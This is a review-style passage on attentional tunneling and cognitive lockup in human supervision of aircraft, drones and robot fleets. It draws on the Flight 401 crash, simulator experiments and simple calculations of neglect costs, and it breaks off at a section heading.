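# Attentional Tunneling in the Supervision of Vehicle and Robot Fleets

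## What is attentional tunneling, and when is staying with one unit a mistake?

Attentional tunneling means staying with one display, task or machine for too long when others also need watching. An operator supervising a fleet of vehicles or robots may become absorbed in one machine and find out too late that another has stopped or gone off course. Much of the research comes from aviation, as does the standard example, the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401.

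On the night of December 29, 1972, the flight, a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people aboard, was preparing to land at Miami when the green light that confirms the nose landing gear is locked down did not come on. The crew abandoned the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west to work on the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board had both flight recorders, so its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) describes the next few minutes almost to the second.

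The indicator light had failed because two bulbs had burned out. The captain had the first officer engage the autopilot. The first officer then pulled out the light's lens assembly and jammed it while trying to put it back. The captain helped with the lens, and twice told the second officer to go down into a bay below the flight deck and check the gear by eye. Meanwhile the autopilot had stopped holding altitude, perhaps because the captain had pressed on the control wheel while turning to speak. One or both pilots had also reduced engine power, apparently without checking the altimeter. At 23:40:38 a half-second chime signalled that the aircraft was 250 feet off its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it or corrected the descent, and the aircraft hit the ground 94 seconds later. Ninety-nine people died in the crash, and two survivors later died of their injuries.

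The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes. It also found that the captain had not made sure one pilot was watching the aircraft's progress at all times.

### From the cockpit to the fleet

Fleet operators leave most of the control to machines all day, as the pilots of Flight 401 had done for a few minutes. In supervisory control, machines act mostly on their own while a person monitors them and steps in when needed. Each vehicle, robot or software agent the person supervises is a unit. The operator works with one unit for a while (the interaction time) and then leaves it alone until the next visit (the neglect time). Every minute spent interacting with one unit adds a minute of neglect for all the others.

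Neglect reduces the operator's situation awareness, the knowledge of what each unit is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. For pilots, *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* describes it as a moment-by-moment ability to monitor and understand the aircraft, its systems and its surroundings. The paper's central claim is that this takes active attention and inference. On this view, automation replaces much of the manual work with a different kind of work, keeping track of what the automation is doing.

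Later studies repeatedly quote the definition of tunneling from Wickens (2005), *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*. By this definition, a person tunnels when they attend to one source of information, one explanation or one goal for longer than is optimal, given what they should expect to lose by missing events elsewhere, overlooking other explanations or leaving other tasks undone. An operator can therefore tunnel on a video feed, a theory about why a robot is stuck, or the goal of getting it moving again.

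This definition sets no time limit, since thirty seconds may be too long in one fleet and ten minutes acceptable in another. It also uses expected cost, meaning the likelihood of trouble elsewhere multiplied by the harm it would do, so the outcome alone does not show whether an operator tunneled. An operator who ignores seven vehicles for ten minutes may have tunneled even if nothing goes wrong, and one who stays with a burning vehicle while another runs out of battery may have chosen correctly.

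Cognitive lockup is closely related to attentional tunneling. Moray and Rotenberg introduced the term in 1989 for operators' tendency to deal with faults one after another, and later work stresses the danger that this delays the response to a more urgent fault. Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, describes it as persisting in completing a task after priorities have shifted. Lockup is a pattern in how operators handle faults, while tunneling is broader and implies a judgment that the operator stayed too long. Both terms fit Flight 401, but an operator absorbed in the camera feed of a healthy drone is tunneling without lockup. Conversely, an operator who spends five more seconds finishing a repair before turning to a more urgent one shows lockup but may not be tunneling, because they may lose less by finishing than by coming back later.

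### Sensible triage, and other ways to miss a problem

Staying with one unit is often right. *Executive Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Applied Attention Theory*, describes a model by Freed in which four considerations should govern a switch between tasks. The first is urgency, which depends on how much time is left before it is too late to start. A four-minute job due in five minutes, for example, has one minute of slack. The others are what is lost by not doing the task at all, how long it takes, and what is lost by switching. The chapter adds that a system's dynamics determine how long a person can safely neglect it. A pilot can neglect a large aircraft in still air for longer than a light one in turbulence, and can neglect a helicopter only very briefly because it is unstable. By the same reasoning, a drone that drifts needs attention sooner than a ground robot that halts when confused.

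Ignoring some units completely can even be the right choice. De Silva and Ma (2018), in *Optimal allocation of attentional resource to multiple items with unequal relevance*, calculated how an observer should divide a fixed amount of attention among items that differ in how likely they are to matter. Dividing it in proportion to that likelihood is generally not the best policy. In some tasks, when the total amount is small, the best policy gives no attention to items that still have some chance of mattering. They studied visual perception, not fleet management, but the same reasoning applies to an operator short of attention, who should not necessarily spread it over every unit.

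In a simulator study by Raby and Wickens, described in the textbook chapter, pilots under rising workload dropped optional tasks before recommended ones and recommended ones before essential ones. They were less good at rescheduling the essential tasks as the workload changed, plausibly because scheduling itself takes effort. The better pilots switched between tasks more rapidly. However, delaying a switch by a few seconds can be reasonable, because people resume a task faster if they left it at a natural stopping point. A short delay on its own is therefore poor evidence of tunneling.

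Other lapses can leave a unit in trouble without tunneling. On a long, quiet watch, a bored operator may miss a failure because nothing is holding their attention. This calls for a different remedy than tunneling does, although the two overlap somewhat: Wickens counts complacency induced by automation among the conditions that produce tunneling. Operators can also forget a unit. In Los Angeles in 1991, an air-traffic controller who was handling several aircraft and switching readily among them placed one on an active runway, turned to a number of unrelated matters and forgot to return to it. Another aircraft then landed on the same runway.

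An operator can also look straight at a signal and not notice it. Kennedy (2021) defines inattentional blindness as the failure to notice a clearly visible but unexpected event while attention is engaged elsewhere. The equivalent for sounds is inattentional deafness. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments in which people missed a sound more often when a simultaneous visual search was harder, even when they had good reason to expect the sound. The unheard chime on Flight 401 looks like an example. These are failures of perception, whereas tunneling is a failure in how a person distributes time and effort. They often occur together, and some authors treat them as the same thing. *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy* (Grivel, Berthelot and colleagues, 2024) describes tunneling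 as a state in which pilots cannot detect visual alarms because they are focused on the task. This description leaves out the consequences of neglecting other tasks, so it gives no basis for saying that the pilot should have been looking elsewhere.

### Eight vehicles and one rescue

A small calculation can estimate the expected harm from neglect. Suppose one operator supervises eight vehicles. Each needs help on average every ten minutes, at random moments, and most requests take only seconds to settle. They have to be this short because, if every request took four minutes, an operator who never rested could keep only three or four vehicles going, since (10 + 4) / 4 = 3.5. Now one vehicle gets into serious difficulty, and its rescue will take four minutes.

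The chance that each other vehicle needs help within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−t/10), or 0.33 for four minutes. On average, about 2.3 of the seven others will therefore need help before the rescue ends. If the operator never looks up, those vehicles will have waited an average of about 128 seconds by the end of the rescue. The expected number needing help is 1.0 in a fleet of four and 4.9 in a fleet of sixteen, but the average wait is the same.

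Suppose instead that the operator looks up for two seconds every 30 seconds, seven times in all. The rescue takes 14 seconds longer, but the average time to notice a problem falls to about 15 seconds, and the total unnoticed trouble across the fleet falls from about 295 seconds to about 35. The operator prevents 260 seconds of unnoticed trouble by delaying the rescue 14 seconds, so never looking up is better only if each second of delay to the rescue does roughly 19 times as much harm as a second of unnoticed trouble elsewhere. Some rescues are that urgent, such as when a vehicle is stuck on a railway crossing, but most surely are not.

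Seven glances is an arbitrary number, and fewer would also help:

| Glances during the rescue | Delay to the rescue (seconds) | Average time to notice a problem (seconds) | Total unnoticed trouble (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 128 | 295 |
| 1 | 2 | 62 | 143 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 70 |
| 7 | 14 | 15 | 35 |

The first glance helps the most. A single glance at the halfway point cuts unnoticed trouble by about 152 seconds and delays the rescue by two, so an operator who refuses even that must consider each second of delay to the rescue as bad as about 76 seconds of unnoticed trouble. Going from three glances to seven cuts unnoticed trouble by only another 35 seconds or so and adds eight seconds of delay, a ratio of a little over 4 to 1, so a reasonable operator might well decline. Later glances help less because unnoticed trouble grows roughly with the square of the time between glances.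 Doubling that time doubles the number of failures, and each one waits about twice as long.

*Attention when you need* (Matthew, Boominathan and colleagues, 2025) studies how often an idealized agent should look for a signal it must detect when attending carries a penalty. When the penalty for intense focus is very high, the best policy is to let attention build up as evidence of the signal accumulates. When the penalty is more moderate, the best policy is to check rhythmically, and to check more often when signals are more frequent or briefer, or when detecting one is worth more. The model has one task and no fleet, but it supports the view that regular glances can be the best policy rather than just a compromise.

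The figure of 19 rests on some generous assumptions. It ignores the few extra failures that occur while the glances prolong the rescue. It also allows no time for the operator to resume the rescue after each glance, although Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder, whose study appears in *Executive Control*, found delays of more than a second when pilots alternated between two simulated unmanned aircraft. If each glance takes three seconds, the ratio falls from 19 to about 12. The calculation also assumes that every glance reveals every problem. If each glance had only an even chance of revealing a given problem, the average time to notice it could triple, to as much as 45 seconds.

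A more serious objection is that noticing the second vehicle's problem helps only if the operator can then act, for instance by ordering that vehicle to pull over, or can hand one of the two over to a colleague. Otherwise the second vehicle still waits until the rescue is finished, and it waits longer because the glances delay the rescue.

Before Flight 401 crashed, the approach controller in Miami, who had five other flights to handle, noticed that the radar showed it at 900 feet. The controller asked the crew how things were coming along. They replied that they would like to turn back, the controller approved the turn, and the aircraft crashed about half a minute after the question. The controller had gone back to the other five flights because the equipment sometimes showed a wrong altitude for up to three sweeps and no procedure required controllers to warn crews about terrain. The NTSB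 later recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration look into procedures for controllers to help crews in such cases.

### How researchers measure tunneling

Experimenters cannot directly measure whether a person stayed "longer than optimal", so they measure neglect. The two most common behavioral measures are whether the person misses a rare event and how much their performance on the other tasks deteriorates, according to the doctoral dissertation *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025).

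An experimenter can surprise a participant with a rare event only so many times, so Begault and colleagues used a task that repeats. Participants memorized sequences of numbers or colors on a touchpad while listening for their own call sign in a stream of spoken numbers. The researchers gave positive feedback only for the memory task to induce tunneling, which they defined as a significant drop in the number of call signs detected. This method produces plenty of data, but it fits Wickens's definition poorly, because a participant who stops listening when nothing in the experiment rewards it is arguably allocating attention quite well.

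Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, avoided that problem by giving their two tasks equal priority. Eighteen military pilots in a simulator kept the wings level while also aiming their heads at a moving target. The researchers counted how often each pilot steered into a roll instead of out of it. Pilots made on average 2.8 such errors with no target to follow, 3.9 when the aiming was easy and 4.9 when it was difficult. The aiming task plainly made their flying worse, but these error counts cannot show whether the pilots dwelt too long on the target or simply could not do two things at once.

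For fleets, the time an operator takes to notice or respond to an event is a more relevant measure than whether the operator missed it. *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, a study of 16 pilots in a realistic flight simulator, measured how long pilots took to start a new high-priority task. This measure shows how slow a response was, and an experimenter can compare it directly with the time available.

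Eye tracking provides the remaining measures. In *The effects of task difficulty on gaze behaviour during landing* (Ayala, Zafar and colleagues, 2023), 18 pilots with little flying experience made simulated landings, half of them in calm air and half in strong wind. The researchers divided the view into ten areas, seven of them cockpit instruments and three outside. The pilots spent a larger share of their time looking at the runway in wind. The researchers also calculated gaze entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the proportion of looks that land on each area. It is zero if every look lands on the same area and about 3.3 bits if the looks are spread evenly over all ten. The average fell from 1.7 bits in calm air to 1.5 in wind, which is roughly like going from an even spread over 3.2 areas to one over 2.8.

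The same study counted long unbroken looks outside, defined as at least ten seconds without a glance inside the cockpit. These rose from 2.0 per landing in calm air, totaling 35 of 132 seconds, to 2.4 in wind, totaling 45 of 146 seconds. The researchers shortened the window from 30 seconds to ten because the longer one was too coarse to show the cycling of gaze that they could see on video, so the ten-second figure has no basis in safety.

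These long looks may not have been mistakes. In a crosswind a pilot has to watch the aircraft's line to the runway continually, which means looking outside much of the time, and 95% of the windy landings succeeded. Ayala and colleagues accept that a narrower scan may reflect either good focus or poor monitoring. Their evidence for poor monitoring is suggestive at most. The long looks went on for longer in the landings that failed, but there were too few failures for a statistical test. The 11 least experienced pilots also had more long looks than the 7 who already held a licence. A follow-up, *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty*, keeps the ten-second rule and labels every such look "cognitive tunneling", although the data had not shown whether these looks were mistakes.

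Researchers who use eye tracking mostly assume that people are thinking about whatever they are looking at, but pilots can pick up some information from their peripheral vision. *Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots’ expertise* gives the example of the moving airspeed tape, whose motion a pilot may register without looking at it. Someone can therefore look at one area for a long time and still have some awareness of others. They can also glance at an alarm without taking it in.

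During a ten-second look at one vehicle in the fleet of eight, trouble among the other seven goes unnoticed for a little over half a second on average. A four-minute look is 24 times as long and leads to about 500 times as much unnoticed trouble. To judge either look, an observer would need information that an eye tracker doesn't record: how often the other units fail, how much harm each second of delay does, and whether the operator could have done anything about it.

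## Do operators busy with one vehicle miss failures on another?

In a simulator, an experimenter can make a vehicle fail at a chosen moment, such as just after the operator has become busy with something else, and then time the response. Researchers at the University of Illinois did this in two experiments with student pilots and simulated drones. The first used one drone and the second used one or two. Pilots with a second drone overlooked more targets on the ground and, unless an alarm sounded, took longer to notice failures. However, this seems to have happened mostly because they had too much to monitor, not because they fixated on one drone.

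### A failure in the middle of an inspection

At the time of the first experiment, two people operated each US Army drone, and the Army hoped that one person could eventually run two or more. In *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, Wickens and Dixon (2002) had 18 pilots fly reconnaissance missions of 50 to 70 minutes to see how much work a single drone involved. Each pilot used one screen with four windows: a camera image of the ground, a map, a box for instructions and a set of four gauges for the drone's systems.

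A mission had ten legs. On each leg, the pilot steered to a set of coordinates, watched the camera image for a camouflaged bunker along the way, and answered a question about the weapons around a building at the destination. Inspecting a bunker or building was hard because the pilot had to put the drone into an automatic holding pattern, zoom in, and try to keep the target in view while working out, for example, whether the tanks were north or east of it.

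A gauge needle drifted into a red zone eight times per mission and stayed there for about 30 seconds each time. The pilot then had to press a button, identify the gauge and type in the drone's current coordinates. Some of these failures began while the pilot was setting a course, some in routine flight and some around the time a bunker came into view. Others began about five seconds after the pilot started inspecting a bunker or a destination. Every pilot flew one mission with visual displays alone, one with a sound alarm for each failure and instructions read aloud, and one with an autopilot.

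The alarm significantly improved detection during course-setting and routine flight, and pilots responded faster. During inspections, it did not significantly improve detection or response speed. Wickens and Dixon concluded that inspecting a target caused "total cognitive lockout", meaning the pilot either did not take in the sound or chose not to deal with it.

The detection rates give this reading little support. With the three kinds of mission combined, pilots detected more than 86% of every type of failure, and the types did not differ significantly. Wickens and Dixon mention a drop with visual displays alone, from 85% in routine flight to 72% during bunker inspections, but they report no test of it. Pilots could meet a failure during an inspection only after spotting the bunker, which they often failed to do, so the 72% comes from relatively few cases. The researchers also did not test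 whether the alarm helped more in routine flight than during inspections. They found a significant benefit in one and not the other, but two benefits of similar size can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

High detection rates do not rule out lockout, however. A bunker inspection took about 15 seconds, so a needle that moved into the red five seconds after the inspection began would still be there for some 20 seconds after it ended. A pilot who ignored everything else during the inspection could see the needle afterward and still be credited with a detection. Wickens and Dixon accept that their data do not exclude this possibility.

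Response times are more informative. Pilots took 7 seconds longer to deal with a failure during a bunker inspection than during routine flight, and 10 seconds longer during an inspection at the destination. If every pilot finished the bunker inspection before dealing with the failure, the added delay should be about 10 seconds, the time left in the inspection when the needle moves. A delay of 7 seconds therefore suggests that many pilots did finish inspecting first. Destination inspections lasted longer, between 21 and 29 seconds in the follow-up experiment, so finishing those first should have added something like 16 to 24 seconds, well above the 10 observed.

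A long response time does not show that the pilot was unaware of the failure, because the clock stopped only when the pilot had finished typing the coordinates. Some pilots may have noticed the needle at once and decided to finish the inspection first. That would have been reasonable, since the inspection had only seconds left and nothing in the simulation got worse in the meantime.

The clearest neglect in this experiment was the reverse, with gauge failures leading pilots to miss bunkers. With visual displays alone, pilots normally spotted about half the bunkers, but only 17% when a gauge failed around the time the bunker came into view, a significant difference. With the alarm, the difference was much smaller and not significant, apparently because pilots dealt with the failure five or six seconds sooner and got back to the camera image in time. A bunker soon slid off the screen for good,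 whereas a needle stayed in the red for half a minute. How much a few seconds of absorption matters therefore depends on how long the evidence of a problem lasts.

### Adding a second drone

In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) repeated the experiment with a second drone, which had its own screen, joystick and keypad. The abstract gives 24 pilots, but the methods section gives 36, which fits the statistics. Twelve pilots used visual displays alone, 12 had audible alarms and spoken instructions, and 12 had the autopilot. Each pilot flew one mission with one drone and another with two.

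| Measure | Display | One drone | Two drones | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | Visual only | 85% | 73% | No |
| | Sound alarms | 92% | 98% | No |
| | Autopilot | 93% | 83% | Yes, barely |
| Time to detect a failure | Visual only | 7.2 s | 10.9 s | Yes, barely |
| | Sound alarms | 3.6 s | 3.9 s | No |
| | Autopilot | 8.3 s | 11.2 s | Yes |
| Bunkers detected | Visual only | 57% | 40% | Yes (one test for all three groups) |
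| | Sound alarms | 45% | 28% | |
| | Autopilot | 92% | 79% | |

The fall from 85% to 73% was far from statistically significant and, with so few failures per pilot, could easily be due to chance. The evidence that pilots became slower is somewhat stronger, but not as strong as the paper suggests. For the visual displays, the paper reports a p-value below 0.01, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.05. The analysis also treated every failure as an independent observation, although the roughly 90 observations came from only 12 pilots. This makes a difference look more certain than it is.

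Sound alarms nearly eliminated the problem. Across both missions, pilots with alarms detected significantly more failures than pilots with visual displays alone, and detected them in less than half the time. The alarms also seem to have worked during inspections, when pilots detected nearly every failure, but there were too few failures of each type to test this separately. Wickens and colleagues attribute the difference from the first experiment to the prizes, which would mean the earlier lockout was at least partly voluntary.

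Bunker detection was the only measure that clearly got worse. Pilots in all three groups found a smaller share of bunkers with two drones than with one. They missed some because poor steering kept the bunkers off the camera image. But even when bunkers appeared on screen, pilots with only visual displays detected 52% of them with two drones, down from 76% with one.

The pilots maintained their performance on what they considered their main job. They steered as accurately with two drones as with one, and their reports on the destinations were not significantly slower or less accurate. But they called up their instructions again far more often, presumably because switching between drones made the instructions harder to remember.

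These percentages describe how well the pilot watched each drone, but an army might care more about the total number of bunkers found. With ten bunkers on each drone's route, a pilot with visual displays alone would find 5.7 using one drone and 8 using two. With the autopilot, the totals would be 9.2 and 15.8. For finding bunkers, the second drone was still worth having, even though the pilot watched each drone less well. But the number of missed failures would more than double, because two drones have twice as many failures and the pilot misses a larger share of them.

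### Did work on one drone block the other?

Wickens and colleagues also tested whether pilots ignored one drone until they had finished with the other. Under such strict lockout, a task that came up on the right-hand drone five seconds into a 20-second job on the left would wait 15 seconds, and one that came up ten seconds in would wait 10 seconds. The response to the second task should therefore take a second longer for every second earlier that the task arrives.

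The researchers plotted the response time to the second task against its arrival time for all the cases in which tasks on the two drones overlapped. The correlation was 0.13, whereas strict lockout seemed to require a strong negative one. They concluded that pilots were not putting off the second task until they had finished the first. Pilots also finished the first task sooner when the second arrived sooner, with a correlation of 0.68, and the researchers took this to mean that pilots hurried when they saw more work coming.

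Both correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The prediction that the wait shortens by one second for each second later the second task arrives holds only if first tasks all take about the same time, but they ranged from quick gauge repairs to long inspections. A longer first task tends to leave more time both before and after the second task arrives, which hides the pattern that lockout would otherwise produce. If second tasks arrive at random moments and the standard deviation of first-task length is 60% of the average, complete lockout gives a correlation of only about −0.1. Differences in the length of second tasks would bring it even closer to zero.

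Under the same assumptions, the second task's arrival time and the first task's length would have a correlation of about 0.67 even if nobody hurried, because a second task can arrive late only during a long first one. Wickens and colleagues found almost the same correlation, 0.68. They report similar results for separate kinds of task pairs, such as a destination inspection with a gauge failure. Task lengths should vary less within a single kind of pair, so these results are better evidence against lockout, but the paper gives no figures for them.

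The alarm times are more convincing. Pilots with two drones and sound alarms took an average of 3.9 seconds to detect a failure, and the average varied by only two or three seconds depending on what they were doing at the time. They probably could not have responded this quickly if they had been ignoring one drone for the length of an inspection on the other.

Another comparison suggests that pilots may have switched between tasks too often. The researchers took pairs of overlapping tasks, one on each drone, and compared the time a pilot needed to finish both with the sum of the times for each task alone. A pilot who did one and then the other would need exactly the sum. Pilots often needed more, especially when they had only visual displays, which suggests that they lost time whenever they moved between screens. They needed less than the sum only when an inspection on one drone overlapped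 with a gauge failure on the other and an alarm sounded, but there were too few of these cases to test.

Doing the tasks in turn would therefore often have been quicker, but it would also have left one drone unwatched for longer. People in an earlier experiment by Moray and Rotenberg, which Wickens and colleagues describe, seemed more fixated on a single fault. They supervised four simulated hydraulic systems, and when a second system failed 75 seconds after the first, they took much longer to detect the second failure than the first.

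### Stuck on one drone, or stretched between two?

Operators can miss a vehicle's failure because of fixation, when they have chances to check that vehicle but don't, or because of load, when they take those chances and still can't keep up. A count of missed failures doesn't distinguish the two causes. A rough estimate of how many events a pilot with two drones would miss without any fixation helps somewhat to separate them.

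Suppose the pilot switches quickly between two drones and spends half the time looking at each. A pilot who watches only one drone misses a failure by missing it in both halves of the time it is visible. The chance of missing it with half the looking time is therefore the square root of the chance with full looking time. With visual displays alone, pilots missed 15% of failures on one drone. The square root of 0.15 is 0.39, so with two drones they should miss 39% of failures and detect 61%.

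If the pilot watches one drone for several minutes before turning to the other, most events happen either on the watched drone, where the usual detection rate applies, or on the other, where the pilot sees nothing. This halves the overall detection rate, to about 43%.

| Event | One drone | Two drones, predicted for long stays | Two drones, predicted for quick switching | Two drones, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
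| Failures, visual displays only | 85% | 43% | 61% | 73% |
| Failures, autopilot | 93% | 47% | 74% | 83% |
| Bunkers on screen, visual displays only | 76% | 38% | 51% | 52% |
| Bunkers on screen, autopilot | 92% | 46% | 72% | 79% |

In every row, the pilots did at least as well as we would expect if they switched quickly between drones, and much better than if they stayed on one drone for a long time. Divided attention is enough to explain everything they missed. They may have done better than predicted on failures because they could see a moving needle in their peripheral vision, or because they tried harder with two drones.

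The calculation is crude. It assumes that a pilot is equally likely to notice an event in each second spent looking, and the observed rates come from only 12 pilots per display. It also uses averages, which would hardly change if a pilot fixated badly once in a mission but otherwise switched attention well, even though that one lapse could lose a drone.

The autopilot results also suggest that workload was the reason pilots missed bunkers. With two drones, pilots using the autopilot detected 79% of the bunkers that appeared on screen, compared with 52% for pilots who steered themselves. In the one-drone experiment, the figures were 90% and 66%. If pilots had simply been fixated on the wrong thing, there would be less reason to expect such a large gain from reducing their work.

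Load alone becomes a serious problem as a fleet grows. By the same arithmetic, a pilot with the autopilot and no alarms who switched perfectly evenly between drones would detect 49% of 30-second failures with four drones and 28% with eight. The true figures would probably be somewhat higher, since pilots with two drones detected more failures than predicted. But a supervisor of eight vehicles who relied only on looking would still miss many brief failures, even without dwelling too long on any one vehicle.

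### Larger fleets

Experiments with more vehicles tend to measure waiting instead of missed failures. The earlier figure of 3.5 vehicles per operator, for ten minutes of neglect time and four of interaction time, came from a standard formula. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this is too optimistic, because a vehicle that needs help often has to wait for it. They add the waiting time (WT) to the interaction time (IT) and leave the neglect time (NT) as it was:

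capacity = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each vehicle in the example waits two minutes for every visit, the estimate falls from 3.5 to about 2.7.

In an experiment that measured how long drones waited for their operators, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. The drones flew themselves, while the operators changed routes to avoid new threats and, in most versions, gave the orders to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Waits averaged 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed anything, 82 seconds while the operator worked on the drone's problem, and 35 seconds when the drone was queued behind another. Unnoticed needs made up 63% of all waiting in the seven-event session and 72% in the 13-event session. Allowing for waiting reduced estimates of how many drones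 one operator could handle in the 13-event session by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning software.

The 264 seconds were probably not due mainly to fixation, because Cummings and Mitchell counted a need as unnoticed only when the operator was not engaged in any other task. If a drone waited while the operator worked on another one and then got attention straight away, they counted the wait as queuing. Most of the waiting therefore happened while operators appeared to have time to spare. Typically, an operator forgot to give the order to arm and fire, or let a drone fly into a danger area without changing its route.

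Operators may have been less idle than they appeared. The experimenters measured activity by mouse clicks and logged screen events, so an operator absorbed in a map without clicking would count as inactive. Unnoticed waiting was also significantly longer in the harder session, which would be odd if boredom were the only cause.

One group does seem to have fixated, but on the schedule rather than on a drone. Their software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes to relieve them. According to Cummings and Mitchell, these operators spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of what the drones needed at the time. In Wickens's terms, they tunneled on a goal. In the harder session, their drones waited unnoticed for significantly longer than those of the group whose software armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected. But each group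 had only three people, and the second group also had less to do.

Load is easier to isolate when every vehicle needs help at once. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide between one and four automated cars through simulated road works, with two minutes to get all of them through. Drawing a car's path by dragging the mouse took at least ten inputs at the starting zoom level, so four cars needed about 40, or one every three seconds. Choosing among software-suggested paths took at least three inputs per car, or one every ten seconds for four cars. Participants could handle several requests at once, but their performance suffered, and they resolved the fewest requests when they had to drag out the paths. Some cars would have had to wait however well participants divided their attention, and simpler controls shorten that wait.

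An operator with many vehicles may also lose track of where the vehicles are. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) asked five military helicopter pilots to look at a named drone on a map, and timed how long their gaze took to reach it. The median was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, and between 0.54 and 0.75 with four, six or seven. None of the differences was significant. The researchers nevertheless conclude that pilots keep track of far fewer objects than the expected five to seven, and suggest that the difference between two drones and three would have been significant without some slow responses from poorly practiced pilots. The evidence for these claims is weak, because only five pilots took part and they were gaining practice as the number of drones rose during the session.

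In any case, a few tenths of a second hardly matter when drones can wait for minutes. Pilots in the experiment were also told which drone to look for, whereas a supervisor of a real fleet has to notice unprompted that a drone needs attention. Shillig and colleagues had the impression from the gaze recordings that when pilots looked at the wrong drone first, it was often the one they had dealt with most recently, but they did not test this. If it holds up, operators may keep some of their attention on the last vehicle they handled after they have moved on.

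Gaze recordings alone do not show why an operator looked away from one vehicle or failed to. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) presents a tool meant to uncover these reasons by replaying people's own gaze shifts and asking why they left one view and moved to the next. In the study, people watched videos of two robots at work, and their viewing patterns varied considerably. To separate fixation from load, the tool would also have to ask about the times when people did not shift their gaze, and whether they had known that the other robot might need them.

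## Does a rich video feed hold attention more than other displays?

The closest tests of this question used cockpit displays. Pilots flying with a three-dimensional picture of their route missed more hazards outside the window, but in one experiment they noticed more of the changes on the screen. Two recent studies of robot displays show what people look at and what they know about a fleet, but neither compares video with a plainer display.

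### What draws attention, and what keeps it

Researchers often predict where an operator will look with the SEEV model, whose initials stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe it as a weighted sum in which effort counts against a display:

attention to a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value

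Salience is how strongly a display stands out from its background. Effort is the work of moving the eyes or head to it, which grows with the distance between displays. Expectancy is how likely the display is to show something new. Value is the priority of the task the display serves multiplied by how relevant its information is to that task. The model accounted for over 90% of the variation in how pilots of light aircraft divided their looking time, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator.

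An ideal operator would look mostly where expectancy and value are high. Salience and effort explain some departures from this ideal. An operator may glance at a bright display that shows nothing useful, or neglect an important one at the far side of the desk. Operators also depart from the ideal when a display is compelling, meaning that it holds their attention for longer than the expectancy and value of its information justify.

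The term "compelling" can easily become circular, as Iani and Wickens (2007) point out in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*. If researchers call a display compelling because people are slow to leave it, they cannot then use that label to explain the slowness. They have to choose in advance the features they suspect hold attention, such as realism, and test whether people stay longer on displays with those features.

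Video is also hard to fit into the SEEV model, which bases expectancy on how often a display changes. A drone's camera image changes constantly, even when nothing the operator needs to know has happened. If all that movement counts as new information, almost any amount of time spent staring at the video looks justified.

### Flying with a highway in the sky

Much of the worry about compelling cockpit displays concerns the tunnel display, or highway in the sky, which shows the planned route in perspective as a path through the air for the pilot to steer along. Wickens and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Wickens and Alexander as finding that pilots more often missed hazards in their flight path when a compelling 3D display drew their attention into the cockpit.

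In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) pooled 26 studies in which pilots encountered rare events, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light. They divided the total misses by the total events, so larger studies counted for more. Pilots missed 32% of the events, although every event was clearly visible.

| Display | Event | Missed with display | Missed without it | Significant? |
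|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway in the sky | Outside, all events | 45% | 22% | Yes |
| Highway in the sky | Outside, first surprise only | 55% | 33% | Yes |
| Head-up display | Outside | 36% | 27% | Yes |
| Head-up display | Inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% | No |
| Picture of the cleared route | Error in a controller's instruction | 64% | 65% | No |

A conference paper from the same project, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), includes 35 studies and gives 26% instead of 33% for first surprises without the highway. The journal article and Hooey and colleagues both give 33%, so that is probably the better figure. In any case, only ten studies tested the highway.

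All ten put the highway on the instrument panel and the event outside the window. A pilot absorbed in the highway was therefore looking down, and looking down at anything else might also have made the pilot miss an obstacle. Some studies also supplied data for only one side of the comparison, so differences in pilots, events or simulators may explain part of the gap.

Wickens and colleagues then tried to reproduce the gap with an extended version of SEEV. The model moves a simulated eye around the cockpit twice a second and counts an event as missed if the eye does not land on it within 7.5 seconds. To represent the highway, they raised the expectancy and value of the instrument carrying it from 0.4 and 0.3 to the maximum of 1.0, and lowered the value of the outside view from 0.5 to 0.3. The model predicted a gap about as large as the real one without a separate term for compellingness.

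This could mean that pilots looked at the highway so much because it was useful. But the researchers chose these settings. An obstacle on the runway is just as dangerous whichever display the pilot has, so lowering the value of the outside view may describe the tunneling without explaining it.

Head-up displays offer a partial check on the role of distance, because they project flight information onto the pilot's forward view. Pilots using them hardly have to move their eyes to see the runway, yet they still missed more outside events than pilots without them, by 9 percentage points. The difference was larger for the highway, at 23 points, which fits the idea that looking down accounts for some of the extra misses with the highway. However, symbols on a head-up display can also obscure what is behind them. For first surprises, pilots missed 37% with a head-up display and 48% without one,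 but this difference was not significant, and some of the pilots without one were using a highway.

### An experiment that went the other way

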